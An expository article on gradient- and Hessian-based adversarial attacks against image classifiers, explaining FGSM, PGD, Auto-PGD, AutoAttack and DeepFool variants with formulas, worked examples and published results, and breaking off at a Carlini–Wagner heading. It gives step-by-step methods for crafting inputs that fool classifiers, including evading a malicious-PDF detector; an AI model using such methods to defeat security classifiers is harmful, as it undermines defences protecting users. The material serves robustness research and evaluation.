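# Gradient-based and Hessian-based adversarial attacks, and what they show about the geometry of deep networks

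## Adversarial examples, decision boundaries and derivatives of the loss

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the standard case, a neural network labels a photograph correctly but mislabels a copy that people can't tell apart from the original. The pixel-by-pixel difference between the two images is called the perturbation. An algorithm computes it from the network, usually using derivatives of the network's output with respect to the pixels. These algorithms are called attacks because the subject began in computer security. An attack also locates a point near a real image where the network's output label changes, which provides geometric information about the network.

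### From pixels to a class

An image classifier is a function whose input x is a list of D numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. D is 784 for MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and 3,072 for the 32 × 32 colour images in CIFAR-10. The network passes these numbers through a stack of layers whose coefficients, the weights, come from training. The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logits z₁, …, zₙ, and the predicted class is the one with the highest logit.

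The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss L(x) = −log pₜ(x) measures how badly the network has done on an image x whose true class is t. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 1.41 if the second is.

A classifier therefore divides the input space into regions, each with one label. The decision boundary between classes i and j is the set of inputs where zᵢ = zⱼ and no other logit is higher. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the two classes' probabilities are also equal there. For a linear classifier, this boundary is flat and has an explicit equation. For a deep network, nobody can describe the regions in closed form, as Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues note in *Optimism in the Face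 of Adversity* (2020), a review of the geometric side of the field. Researchers therefore have to probe the boundary point by point, mainly with adversarial examples.

### How researchers found adversarial examples

The earliest attacks of this kind targeted spam filters that used linear classifiers, according to Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field. Researchers then increasingly believed that nonlinear models would hold up better. In 2013 Biggio, Corona and colleagues showed, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, that plain gradient descent could defeat nonlinear models too. Their main target was a detector of malicious PDF files that counts keywords in the file. Keywords are easy to add but hard to remove without corrupting the file, so the attack only added them. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear support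 vector machine (an older classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin). Evading a nonlinear version took somewhat more additions.

In the same paper's image example, the attack alters a "3" so that the classifier labels it a "7". The total change in grey level was at most 5,000 over 784 pixels, about 2.5% of the maximum possible, and the result barely resembled a 7. *Wild Patterns* calls these the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear learners, although the printed example uses a linear classifier.

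Attacks on deep networks followed in December 2013 with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, which introduced the term "adversarial examples". They made AlexNet, then a leading network for classifying ImageNet photographs, label a series of ordinary pictures as ostriches by slightly changing the pixels. Over 64 examples, the root-mean-square change per pixel averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 grey levels in a normal image file.

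In their MNIST experiments, a network with two hidden layers of 200 units misclassified 1.54% of the test set. Adversarial changes averaging 0.065 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Stronger random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors on those images. Even noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, left about half of the answers right in the experiment they illustrate. The effect therefore depends heavily on the direction of the change, as well as its size.

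The linear softmax classifier with the weakest regularisation in the same experiments also failed, at an average change of 0.062, so depth does not explain the problem either. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy repeated the point a year later in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), because many readers had taken the finding for a flaw of deep networks in particular. The perturbations also carried over between training runs. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST and tested one on adversarial examples made for the other. The error was only 5.9%, against 2.4% for comparable noise, but when they enlarged the perturbations to 0.1 per pixel it rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise. They guessed that adversarial examples might form rare pockets scattered densely through the input space, somewhat as the rational numbers lie among the reals.

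### Measuring the size of a perturbation

"Slightly changed" needs a definition, and the usual ones are the ℓp norms. Take a patch of four pixels with values 0.50, 0.20, 0.80 and 0.40, and two ways of changing it:

| | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|
| Change to each pixel | +0.03, 0, −0.04, 0 | +0.02, −0.02, +0.02, +0.02 |
| ℓ0: number of changed pixels | 2 | 4 |
| ℓ1: sum of absolute changes | 0.07 | 0.08 |
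| ℓ2: Euclidean length | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| ℓ∞: largest single change | 0.04 | 0.02 |

A is smaller in ℓ0 and ℓ1, and B is smaller in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, so a claim about robustness means little unless it specifies the norm. (ℓ0 is called a norm but strictly isn't one, because doubling a perturbation doesn't change its ℓ0 value.) On real images, the gap between norms grows with the number of pixels. The usual ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03. A perturbation that reaches this limit in all 3,072 coordinates has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5.

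All four norms roughly approximate how noticeable a change is to a person. For example, shifting an image sideways by one pixel changes nothing that matters to a viewer but can produce a large ℓ2 distance.

### Two search problems

Training holds the images fixed and lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. An attack, in the description that Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues give in their lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (2018), holds the weights fixed and optimises over the input. There are two common ways to set up that search, for an image x with true class t:

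| | Minimum-norm attack | Fixed-budget attack |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | minimise ‖r‖ₚ | maximise L(x + r) |
| Condition | the predicted class of x + r is not t | ‖r‖ₚ ≤ ε |
| Pixel range | 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1 |
| What the answer gives | the distance to the boundary | success or failure at radius ε |

Szegedy and colleagues posed the first problem, with the added requirement that the network assign the image to a chosen class. They approximated a solution with L-BFGS, a method that estimates second derivatives from successive gradients. Biggio and colleagues posed a version of the second problem. They reasoned that a defender can easily stop an input that barely crosses the boundary by moving the decision threshold slightly, so a real attacker would rather use the whole allowed perturbation to cause a confident mistake.

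The second problem uses the loss as an imperfect proxy for error. With ten classes, a loss below log 2 ≈ 0.69 guarantees a correct answer and a loss above log 10 ≈ 2.30 guarantees a wrong one. Between these values, the answer can be right or wrong. For example, if a perturbation leaves the true class with probability 0.30 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, the loss is 1.20 and the network is still right. If another perturbation leaves the true class with probability 0.45 and gives 0.55 to a single rival, the loss is only 0.80, but the network is wrong.

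Robust accuracy ties the two problems together. Write d(x) for the length of the smallest perturbation that makes the network wrong on x, and set d(x) = 0 where it is wrong already. A perfect attack with budget ε succeeds exactly when d(x) ≤ ε. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images that survive:

ρ(ε) = share of images with d(x) > ε

Suppose five images have distances 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1. Then ρ(0), the ordinary accuracy, is 80%, ρ(0.5) is 40% and ρ(1) is 20%. One minimum-norm run per image gives the whole curve, while a fixed-budget run gives only one point. The area under the curve equals the mean distance, here 0.48. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues define two measures of robustness, accuracy at a given ε and mean distance to the boundary, and both can be computed from this curve.

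Much of the field still reports accuracy at a single perturbation limit, ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested 30 networks built to resist attack and found that their ranking can depend on which ε is chosen. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks, 17 moved at least five places in the ranking as ε varied in ℓ2. The best of those 20 classified about 68% of test images correctly under attack at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and the best of ten ImageNet networks classified about 54% correctly at 4/255. The choice of norm mattered even more than the choice of ε. One CIFAR-10 network, whose training included ℓ∞ adversarial examples, classified about 67% of images correctly at the standard ℓ∞ limit but about 8% at the standard ℓ1 limit of 12.

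### First and second derivatives with respect to the input

Attacks use derivatives to find a useful direction because, as the noise experiments suggest, random perturbations have to be much longer to work. *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) gives the theory. With high probability, a perturbation in a random direction has to be longer than the shortest one that works by a factor that grows like √D, where D is the number of input dimensions. This is because a random direction has only about 1/√D of its length along any given direction. For an MNIST digit √D is 28, and for a CIFAR-10 picture it is about 55.

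The input gradient g is the vector of first derivatives of the loss with respect to the D input values. Its i-th entry is the rate at which the loss changes as pixel i gets brighter and the other pixels are held fixed. Backpropagation, which computes the gradients used in training, can also compute g.

The input Hessian H is the D × D matrix of second derivatives, with entries Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. *The Hessian*, a course page from Bowdoin College, introduces it as a derivative of the gradient, so Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves from x in the direction of a unit vector v. If H is zero around x, the gradient is constant there and only needs to be computed once. When H is large, the gradient can change quickly, and its value at x may be accurate only very close to x.

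The gradient and Hessian here are taken with respect to the input, not the weights. The two are easy to confuse because a large literature on "the Hessian of a neural network" uses derivatives with respect to the weights, which researchers study to understand training. These derivatives also differ in size. An MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units has about 89,600 weights, so its weight gradient has that many entries. Its input gradient has 784 entries, and its input Hessian has 784², or about 615,000.

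Together the two derivatives give the second-order Taylor expansion, an approximation to the loss for small r:

L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + gᵀr + ½ rᵀHr

The middle term is the contribution of the slope, and the last is the contribution of the curvature. The eigenvectors of H simplify the last term. They are perpendicular directions v₁, …, v_D that H only rescales, Hvᵢ = λᵢvᵢ, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the curvature of the loss along vᵢ. If r has components aᵢ along these directions, the last term is ½(λ₁a₁² + … + λ_D a_D²). The loss curves upward in both directions along vᵢ if λᵢ is positive, curves downward if it is negative, and runs straight if it is zero.

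In a two-pixel example, the loss has slope 1 and no curvature along the first pixel, and slope 0 and a Hessian eigenvalue of 20 along the second. A step of 0.05 raises the loss by 0.05 in the first direction and by 0.025 in the second. At a step of 0.1 the increases are equal. At 0.2 the loss rises by 0.2 in the first direction and by 0.4 in the second, even though the gradient is zero along the second.

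Many networks are piecewise linear, and for these the expansion describes the function at a scale slightly coarser than the linear pieces. H also describes the curvature of the loss, which can differ from that of the decision boundary. Fawzi and colleagues draw strongly nonlinear functions whose decision boundaries are flat.

### An attack as a measurement

Suppose an attack returns a perturbation r of ℓ2 length 0.3 that changes the predicted class. The straight line from x to x + r starts in one region and ends in another, so it must cross a decision boundary, and that boundary is at most 0.3 from x. Every successful attack, however crude, therefore gives an upper bound on d(x), the distance from x to the nearest boundary. As a result, a robust-accuracy curve computed from attacks lies on or above the true curve.

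A failed attack gives no bound on the distance to the decision boundary. In the PDF test that Biggio and colleagues ran in 2013, neural networks at first looked far more robust than support vector machines. The network's score was almost flat away from the boundary, so gradient descent stopped after a few steps. When the researchers added a term that pulled each file towards regions dense with legitimate files, evasion became much more likely. The first attack had failed even though the boundary was within reach, an early case of what is now called gradient masking.

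The smallest perturbation r in the ℓ2 norm also gives the orientation of the decision boundary at the point it reaches. A sphere around x that grows until it first touches the boundary has r as its radius to the point of contact. If the boundary is smooth there, it shares a tangent plane with the sphere, so r is perpendicular to both. This means r is parallel to the gradient of zₜ − zⱼ at that point, where z denotes the logits and j is the class on the other side, provided that no pixel has reached its limit of 0 or 1. Finding r therefore gives the distance to the boundary and its orientation at that point, but not its curvature. An attack that stops at another boundary point still gives an upper bound on the distance, but its direction need not be perpendicular to the boundary.

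Fawzi and colleagues restrict this property to ℓ2 because the growing shape depends on the norm. In ℓ∞ it is a cube, which typically meets a flat boundary at a corner, so the smallest perturbation changes every pixel by the same amount. In ℓ1 it is a diamond, which typically meets the boundary at a tip, so the smallest perturbation changes only one pixel.

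## Attacks that raise the loss within a fixed distance

For a deep network, the fixed-budget problem is usually too hard to solve exactly. The common attacks replace the loss with its first-order approximation L(x) + gᵀr and solve that easier problem exactly. Some attacks do this once, and others repeat the calculation from the new point.

### The fast gradient sign method

Under an ℓ∞ limit, each pixel can move by up to ε regardless of what the others do. The sum gᵀr = g₁r₁ + … + g_D r_D therefore splits into D separate problems. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is rᵢ = ε, and if gᵢ is negative it is rᵢ = −ε. In one line:

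r = ε · sign(g)

This raises the approximated loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_D|), or ε‖g‖₁. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced the formula in 2014 as the fast gradient sign method. The method needs one forward and one backward pass through the network.

Under an ℓ2 limit, the pixels share one budget. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that gᵀr is at most ‖g‖₂‖r‖₂, and the two are equal only when r points along g. The best perturbation is therefore

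r = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

and the approximated loss rises by ε‖g‖₂. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) calls this version "Fast Gradient L₂".

For a gradient of (0.6, −0.2, 0.1) and ε = 0.1, the sign method gives the perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the ℓ2 version gives about (0.094, −0.031, 0.016). The sign method moves the third pixel as far as the first, although its gradient component is one-sixth as large.

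Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, ran the sign and ℓ2 attacks on the same networks. Their MNIST network classified 99.3% of clean digits correctly. A sign step of 0.1 reduced this to 60.4%, and an ℓ2 step of 2.8 reduced it to 14.3%. A sign step of 0.1 in all 784 pixels also has an ℓ2 length of 2.8, so the difference comes from how the attacks distribute the change. The ℓ2 attack can put most of its change into the pixels where the loss has the steepest slope. On CIFAR-10 the two attacks were about equally effective, reducing accuracy to 15.3% and 12.4%.

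In the original experiments on MNIST, a linear softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of digits altered by a sign step of 0.25. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. The step is large, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the digits.

### The linearity argument

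Goodfellow and his co-authors took the success of such a crude method as evidence that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are too linear. Many people had previously blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

An ordinary image file stores 256 levels per colour channel, so a difference smaller than one level carries no information about the scene, and a classifier should ignore it. Yet many such differences can add up to a large change in a linear score s(x) = wᵀx + b. A perturbation r shifts the score by wᵀr, and choosing r = ε · sign(w) makes every term of that sum positive. If the D weights have average absolute value m, the shift is εmD. For a given m, the shift therefore grows with the size of the image, while the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε.

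For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 input values, weights of size 0.05 and ε = 8/255, the aligned perturbation shifts the score by 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 4.82. If each value instead moves by ε in a random direction, most of the terms cancel and the typical shift is εm√D ≈ 0.087, smaller by the same factor of √D ≈ 55 as in the previous section. If a two-class model with this score initially assigns 99% probability to the correct class, the random perturbation lowers that probability to about 98.9%, while the aligned one lowers it to about 44%, so the model misclassifies the image.

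The growth with D depends on the weights staying the same size. If m shrinks like 1/√D as images get larger, the aligned shift grows only like √D and the random shift stays constant. The ratio between them is √D in both cases.

The argument so far applies only to linear models, but it fully explains their adversarial examples. In logistic regression, the loss depends on the image only through the score, so the sign step is exactly the worst perturbation in the box. For a classifier that separates 3s from 7s, this step raised the error from 1.6% to 99%.

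The remaining premise is that deep networks behave enough like linear functions for the same thing to happen to them. The 2014 paper offers this as a hypothesis, mainly because designers choose nearly linear components, as these are easier to train. The most common is the ReLU, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. The hypothesis requires the input gradient to stay roughly constant from x to x + r.

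Some of the paper's experiments support this. Along the sign direction, a maxout network's logits were visibly piecewise linear, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of step sizes. This is evidence against the earlier guess that adversarial examples occur in rare, scattered pockets. When the maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both misclassified an image, their wrong labels matched 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near certain stored points, the figure was 54.3%. The radial basis function network had a 55.4% error rate under attack, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%.

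*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the premise of the linear explanation directly by computing where a network's linear pieces begin and end along a line. The line from an image to the adversarial example that the sign method made from it crossed many pieces, typically more than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. That conclusion seems too strong, because a path can cross hundreds of pieces whose slopes barely differ.

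Later work therefore distinguishes three ranges of distance from an image. Very close to the image, a ReLU network is exactly linear because no unit switches on or off, and far away it is very nonlinear. Researchers dispute whether it is close to linear in between, at the typical distance of an adversarial example. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that two-layer networks with random weights are essentially linear at that distance, so one gradient step of about 1/√D of the input's length, where D is the input dimension, is enough to change the sign of the output. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a gradient step also works on random networks with more layers, but neither result covers trained networks.

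*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) measures how much the gradient of trained networks changes, relative to its starting length, between test images and the edge of the usual ℓ∞ box. The gradient hardly changed in random directions. It changed more in its own direction, because small deviations accumulated. The average change was about the same for CIFAR-100 as for ImageNet, whose images have almost 50 times as many inputs. The paper counts this as support for near-linearity, but its formal definition requires the change to vanish as the dimension grows, and a constant value doesn't show that. The measurements were also made on networks built to resist attack, which may be smoother than ordinary ones. Near-linearity looks like a fair approximation that gets worse in the directions an attack uses.

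### Projected gradient descent

If the gradient changes along the way, an attack can take shorter steps and recompute it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard test of robustness under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD. ("Descent" refers to the negative of the loss. The attack climbs the loss itself.) For an ℓ∞ limit it works as follows:

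1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to every pixel of the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project back into the allowed set: return any pixel that is more than ε from its original value to that limit, and any value outside the range 0 to 1 to the nearest end.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
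6. Restart from a new random point, and count the attack as successful if any run produces a misclassification.

Writing Π for the projection, each step is

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾)) )

If a pixel's original value is 0.500 and the limit is 0.03, the attack can move it anywhere between 0.470 and 0.530. With a step of 0.01, a pixel that starts at 0.512 moves to 0.522 and then to 0.532 if the slope of the loss with respect to that pixel stays positive. The projection reduces 0.532 to 0.530, and the pixel stays there unless the slope changes sign. The ℓ2 version steps along the normalised gradient and shrinks the total perturbation to length ε if it is longer than that.

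The extra steps and restarts matter most on networks that resist a single step. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network on adversarial examples and attacked it at ε = 0.3:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

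On their CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell from 87.3% to 56.1% under the sign method, to 50.0% after seven PGD steps and to 45.8% after 20. On an ordinarily trained MNIST network, the sign method alone was enough to reduce accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

PGD can get stuck at a low local maximum, so the researchers checked how much the starting point matters. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several example images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers. The runs ended at different maxima, about as far apart as random points in the box, and the perturbations were at nearly 90° to one another. The loss dipped along the line between two end points but stayed well above its value at a random point.

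The region around an image therefore seems to contain many separate peaks in the loss, all of similar height. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that there could be isolated higher peaks that gradient methods rarely reach.

Runs may also agree because they all fail for the same reason. If a network's gradients don't help the attack find a higher loss (gradient masking), every run can stop at a similarly low loss. Even without gradient masking, a loss that has levelled off is a poor guide to robustness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded 20-step PGD runs against small networks trained on pictures of clothing. The loss levelled off before the last step, and the average loss curves looked similar for two adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially.

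### Automatic step sizes and other losses

PGD requires the user to choose a step size, and a bad choice makes a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced Auto-PGD, which replaces the fixed step with a rule. The step starts at 2ε, the full width of the box. In a run of 100 iterations, the algorithm checks progress at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since that check and the step was not halved then. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous move as momentum.

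The loss function can cause trouble too. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the probability of the true class approaches 1. If the network is confident enough, the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Anyone can produce this effect by multiplying all the logits by a large constant, which changes none of the predictions. Croce and Hein compared three losses. In the table, the true class has logit 5 and the other two classes have 3 and 1:

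| Loss | Definition | Value | Value with logits × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log pₜ | 0.14 | 0 after rounding |
| Carlini–Wagner | highest other logit − zₜ | −2 | −200 |
| Difference of logits ratio (DLR) | (highest other logit − zₜ) / (highest logit − third-highest logit) | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Unlike cross-entropy, the Carlini–Wagner and DLR losses are positive exactly when the network misclassifies the input. DLR is also unaffected by rescaling the logits.

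On 43 networks designed to resist ℓ∞ attacks, the choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.0%, compared with 54.8% for the most consistently strong fixed-step version. Switching Auto-PGD to the DLR loss lowered average accuracy to 48.5%. In one extreme case, a CIFAR-10 network had 89.5% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0% under a DLR version that targeted particular wrong classes.

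AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, aiming for any wrong class.
- Auto-PGD with a version of DLR aimed at one wrong class at a time, for the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, on the same nine classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

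Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks whose predictions involve no randomness. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. The PGD-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues lost only about one point on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10, so their conjecture was roughly right for their own networks.

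The gradient-free search, Square Attack, was necessary against one defence, which used a discontinuous function that made gradients useless. FAB failed on every image that the network had classified correctly, while Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79.3% to 20.4%. A longer search on 500 images reduced it to 8.0%, so AutoAttack's result of 18.5% for that network was too high.

AutoAttack also misses a few images because it selects target classes by their logits. A class with a lower logit can have a nearer decision boundary if its logit rises quickly as the image changes. Melamed and colleagues instead ranked targets by the gap between the true class's logit and the target's, divided by the norm of that gap's gradient. For a linear classifier, this ratio is the exact ℓ2 distance to the boundary between the two classes. On one ImageNet image, the target class that led to a successful attack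 had the 52nd-highest logit. On nine robust networks, Auto-PGD with this ranking matched the full AutoAttack or beat it by at most 0.07 percentage points, and it ran about five times faster on ImageNet. Ranking targets with a linear model therefore works well even on networks that resist single-step attacks.

AutoAttack is still in standard use. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026), a paper on a new type of robust network, uses it through RobustBench, a public benchmark that ranks networks by robust accuracy.

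### Runs that go in circles

A common recommendation for fixed-step PGD is to allow 1,000 or more steps per image. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found that many of these steps repeat earlier ones. Suppose the gradient keeps pushing one pixel above its upper limit, and the projection keeps returning it to that limit. For a second pixel, the slope of the loss is positive at 0.50 and negative at 0.51. With a step of 0.01, this pixel alternates between the two values, and the attack returns to the same image every two steps.

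Each step depends only on the current image, so a run that returns to an earlier image will repeat the same loop. If no image in the loop fooled the network the first time, continuing the run won't help. The researchers stored a hash of every perturbation and stopped as soon as one recurred. They also stopped when the network made a mistake, a check that several popular software libraries leave out.

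The experiments covered 12 robust networks, with a limit of 1,000 steps and a step size of ε/4. Early stopping left the robust accuracy unchanged. It removed about 90% of the steps on four of the five ImageNet networks, 42% on the fifth, and from under 2% to 96% on the CIFAR networks. For one ImageNet network, the total fell from 29.1 million steps to 2.7 million.

Successful attacks took a median of two or three steps on every network. These runs started at the original image and moved each pixel by at most ε/4 per step, so at least half of the fooled images had an adversarial example within 0.75ε of the original in every pixel. A cycle gives no bound on the distance, because a different start or step size might still succeed.

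Doldo and colleagues also report that fixed-step PGD left lower accuracy than Auto-PGD on five of seven CIFAR networks. This result warrants caution because, on one of the five, their Auto-PGD runs left 69.4% accuracy with 500 steps in total, while Croce and Hein had reported 61.7% with 100 steps and the same loss on what appears to be the same network. More steps should not make the attack that much weaker, so the difference may come from the setup.

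### A direction that starts flat

A single gradient contains only the slopes at one point. In the two-pixel example from the previous section, a perturbation (r₁, r₂) raises the loss by r₁ + 10r₂². If its ℓ2 norm can be at most 0.2, the gradient step changes only the first pixel and raises the loss by 0.2. The best perturbation is about (0.05, 0.19), which raises the loss by 0.425. It mostly changes the second pixel, where the slope at x is zero.

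Recomputing the gradient doesn't help if the search starts exactly at x. The slope along the second pixel is 20r₂, which stays zero while r₂ is zero, so every step goes along the first pixel. A random start that moves the second pixel by 0.01 makes that slope 0.2, and later steps can then move the pixel further.

In real networks, the loss can even go down at first along the straight line from an image to an adversarial example. This happens when the perturbation has a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, as Mądry and colleagues observed for some of the perturbations that PGD found from random starts.

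## Attacks that look for the nearest decision boundary

Minimum-norm attacks estimate the distance from an image to the decision boundary, and several use a formula that is exact for linear classifiers.

### The distance to a flat boundary

For a true class t and a rival class j, let F(x) = zₜ(x) − zⱼ(x) be the gap between their logits. F is positive while the true class is ahead, and it is zero on the boundary between the two classes. For a linear classifier, F(x) = wᵀx + b, so a perturbation r changes the gap by exactly wᵀr. To reach the boundary, r must satisfy wᵀr = −F(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, r therefore needs a length of at least |F(x)| / ‖w‖₂. A perturbation along w has exactly this length:

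r = −F(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

Since w is the gradient of F, the distance is the gap divided by the slope, |F(x)| / ‖∇F(x)‖₂. Melamed and colleagues used this ratio to rank target classes. If one rival class is 2 behind and the gap has a slope of 4, its boundary is 0.5 away. If another is 3 behind but its gap has a slope of 10, its boundary is only 0.3 away.

### DeepFool

On a deep network the formula is only an approximation, so Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, applied it repeatedly:

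1. At the current point, compute the gap and its gradient for every wrong class.
2. Divide each gap by the length of its gradient to estimate the distance to that class's boundary.
3. Step to the nearest of the estimated boundaries.
4. If the network still predicts the original class, repeat from the new point.
5. Multiply the total perturbation by 1.02, because the steps can converge to the boundary without crossing it.

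With two classes, this is a version of Newton's method for finding a zero of F. It needs no step size or penalty weight, and it usually fooled the networks in fewer than three iterations. In principle, each iteration needs a gradient for every class. In later comparisons, it used only 23 to 41 gradients per image on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so those implementations presumably checked only a few likely classes.

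Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured each perturbation's ℓ2 length as a fraction of the image's. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, the average was 0.19% for DeepFool and 4.7% for a sign step large enough to fool the network on 90% of images. The comparison favours DeepFool, since the sign method isn't designed for ℓ2. For ℓ∞, DeepFool divides the gap by ‖∇F‖₁ and moves every pixel by the same amount, which makes it a sign step with an automatically chosen size. Its advantage was smaller in this norm. On MNIST with LeNet, a small early image network, DeepFool needed a perturbation of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the sign method.

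DeepFool was also much faster than the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues. On one CIFAR-10 network, the two attacks found perturbations of almost the same size (2.3% and 2.4%), but DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and L-BFGS took more than 50.

A loose estimate of the distance to the decision boundary can also distort conclusions about training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues continued training a CIFAR-10 network on sign-method examples and tracked its robustness with both attacks. The sign method did not detect a loss of robustness after the first pass through the data, and it overestimated the later improvement.

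### Why crossing the boundary is not enough

DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, which may happen well beyond the boundary. For example, a two-pixel classifier with F(x) = 1 − ‖x‖₂² and no limits on pixel values has a circular boundary of radius 1, with the true class inside. The boundary point nearest to the input (0.5, 0) is (1, 0), at a distance of 0.5.

At the input, F is 0.75 and its gradient is (−1, 0), so DeepFool takes a step of 0.75 / 1 = 0.75. It lands at (1.25, 0), outside the circle, and stops with a perturbation 50% longer than necessary. The step is too long because DeepFool uses the slope at the input, which is 1, but the slope steepens to 2 by the boundary.

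The direction is correct in this case, so a line search, which tries shorter versions of the same perturbation, reduces the length from 0.75 to 0.5. With a less symmetric boundary, the direction can be wrong too. Squashing the circle to half its height gives F(x) = 1 − x₁² − 4x₂². From (0.5, 0.05), the nearest boundary point is 0.362 away, at 67° above the horizontal, but DeepFool moves 0.687 at 22°. A line search shortens this to 0.437, which is still a fifth too long.

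Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, correct the direction by using the fact that the smallest ℓ2 perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary. Their attack first runs DeepFool until the label changes. It then computes n, the gradient of the gap at the new point, as an estimate of the boundary's normal, and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along n:

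r ← (rᵀn / ‖n‖₂²) · n

If the corrected point falls back into the original class, the attack runs DeepFool again from there. Otherwise it finishes with a line search. In the squashed example, one correction turns the perturbation to 47°, and the line search then shortens it to 0.378, about 4% above the minimum. On the circle, DeepFool's step already lies along the normal, so the correction leaves it unchanged and only the line search shortens it, from 0.75 to 0.5.

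Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found both faults in real networks. They measured the cosine of the angle between each perturbation and the boundary's normal, which should be 1 for the smallest possible perturbation. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average cosine was 0.14 for DeepFool and 0.72 for SuperDeepFool. On the much simpler LeNet, the averages were 0.89 and 0.92.

Moving in the wrong direction seems to enlarge DeepFool's perturbations more than overshooting the boundary does. On a Wide ResNet, a larger CIFAR-10 network, a line search reduced DeepFool's typical perturbation size from 0.19 to 0.16. SuperDeepFool reached 0.10 without a line search and 0.09 with one.

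The researchers also tried correcting the direction more often. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's median perturbation was 0.15. Alternating one DeepFool step with one correction gave 0.13, and with three corrections gave 0.14. The standard version, which reaches the boundary before each correction, gave 0.10. Each correction shortens the perturbation, so repeated corrections may undo the progress towards the boundary. The researchers proved that DeepFool steps converge to a boundary point under certain smoothness conditions, but not that the combined method finds the nearest one.

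### The Carlini and Wagner attack

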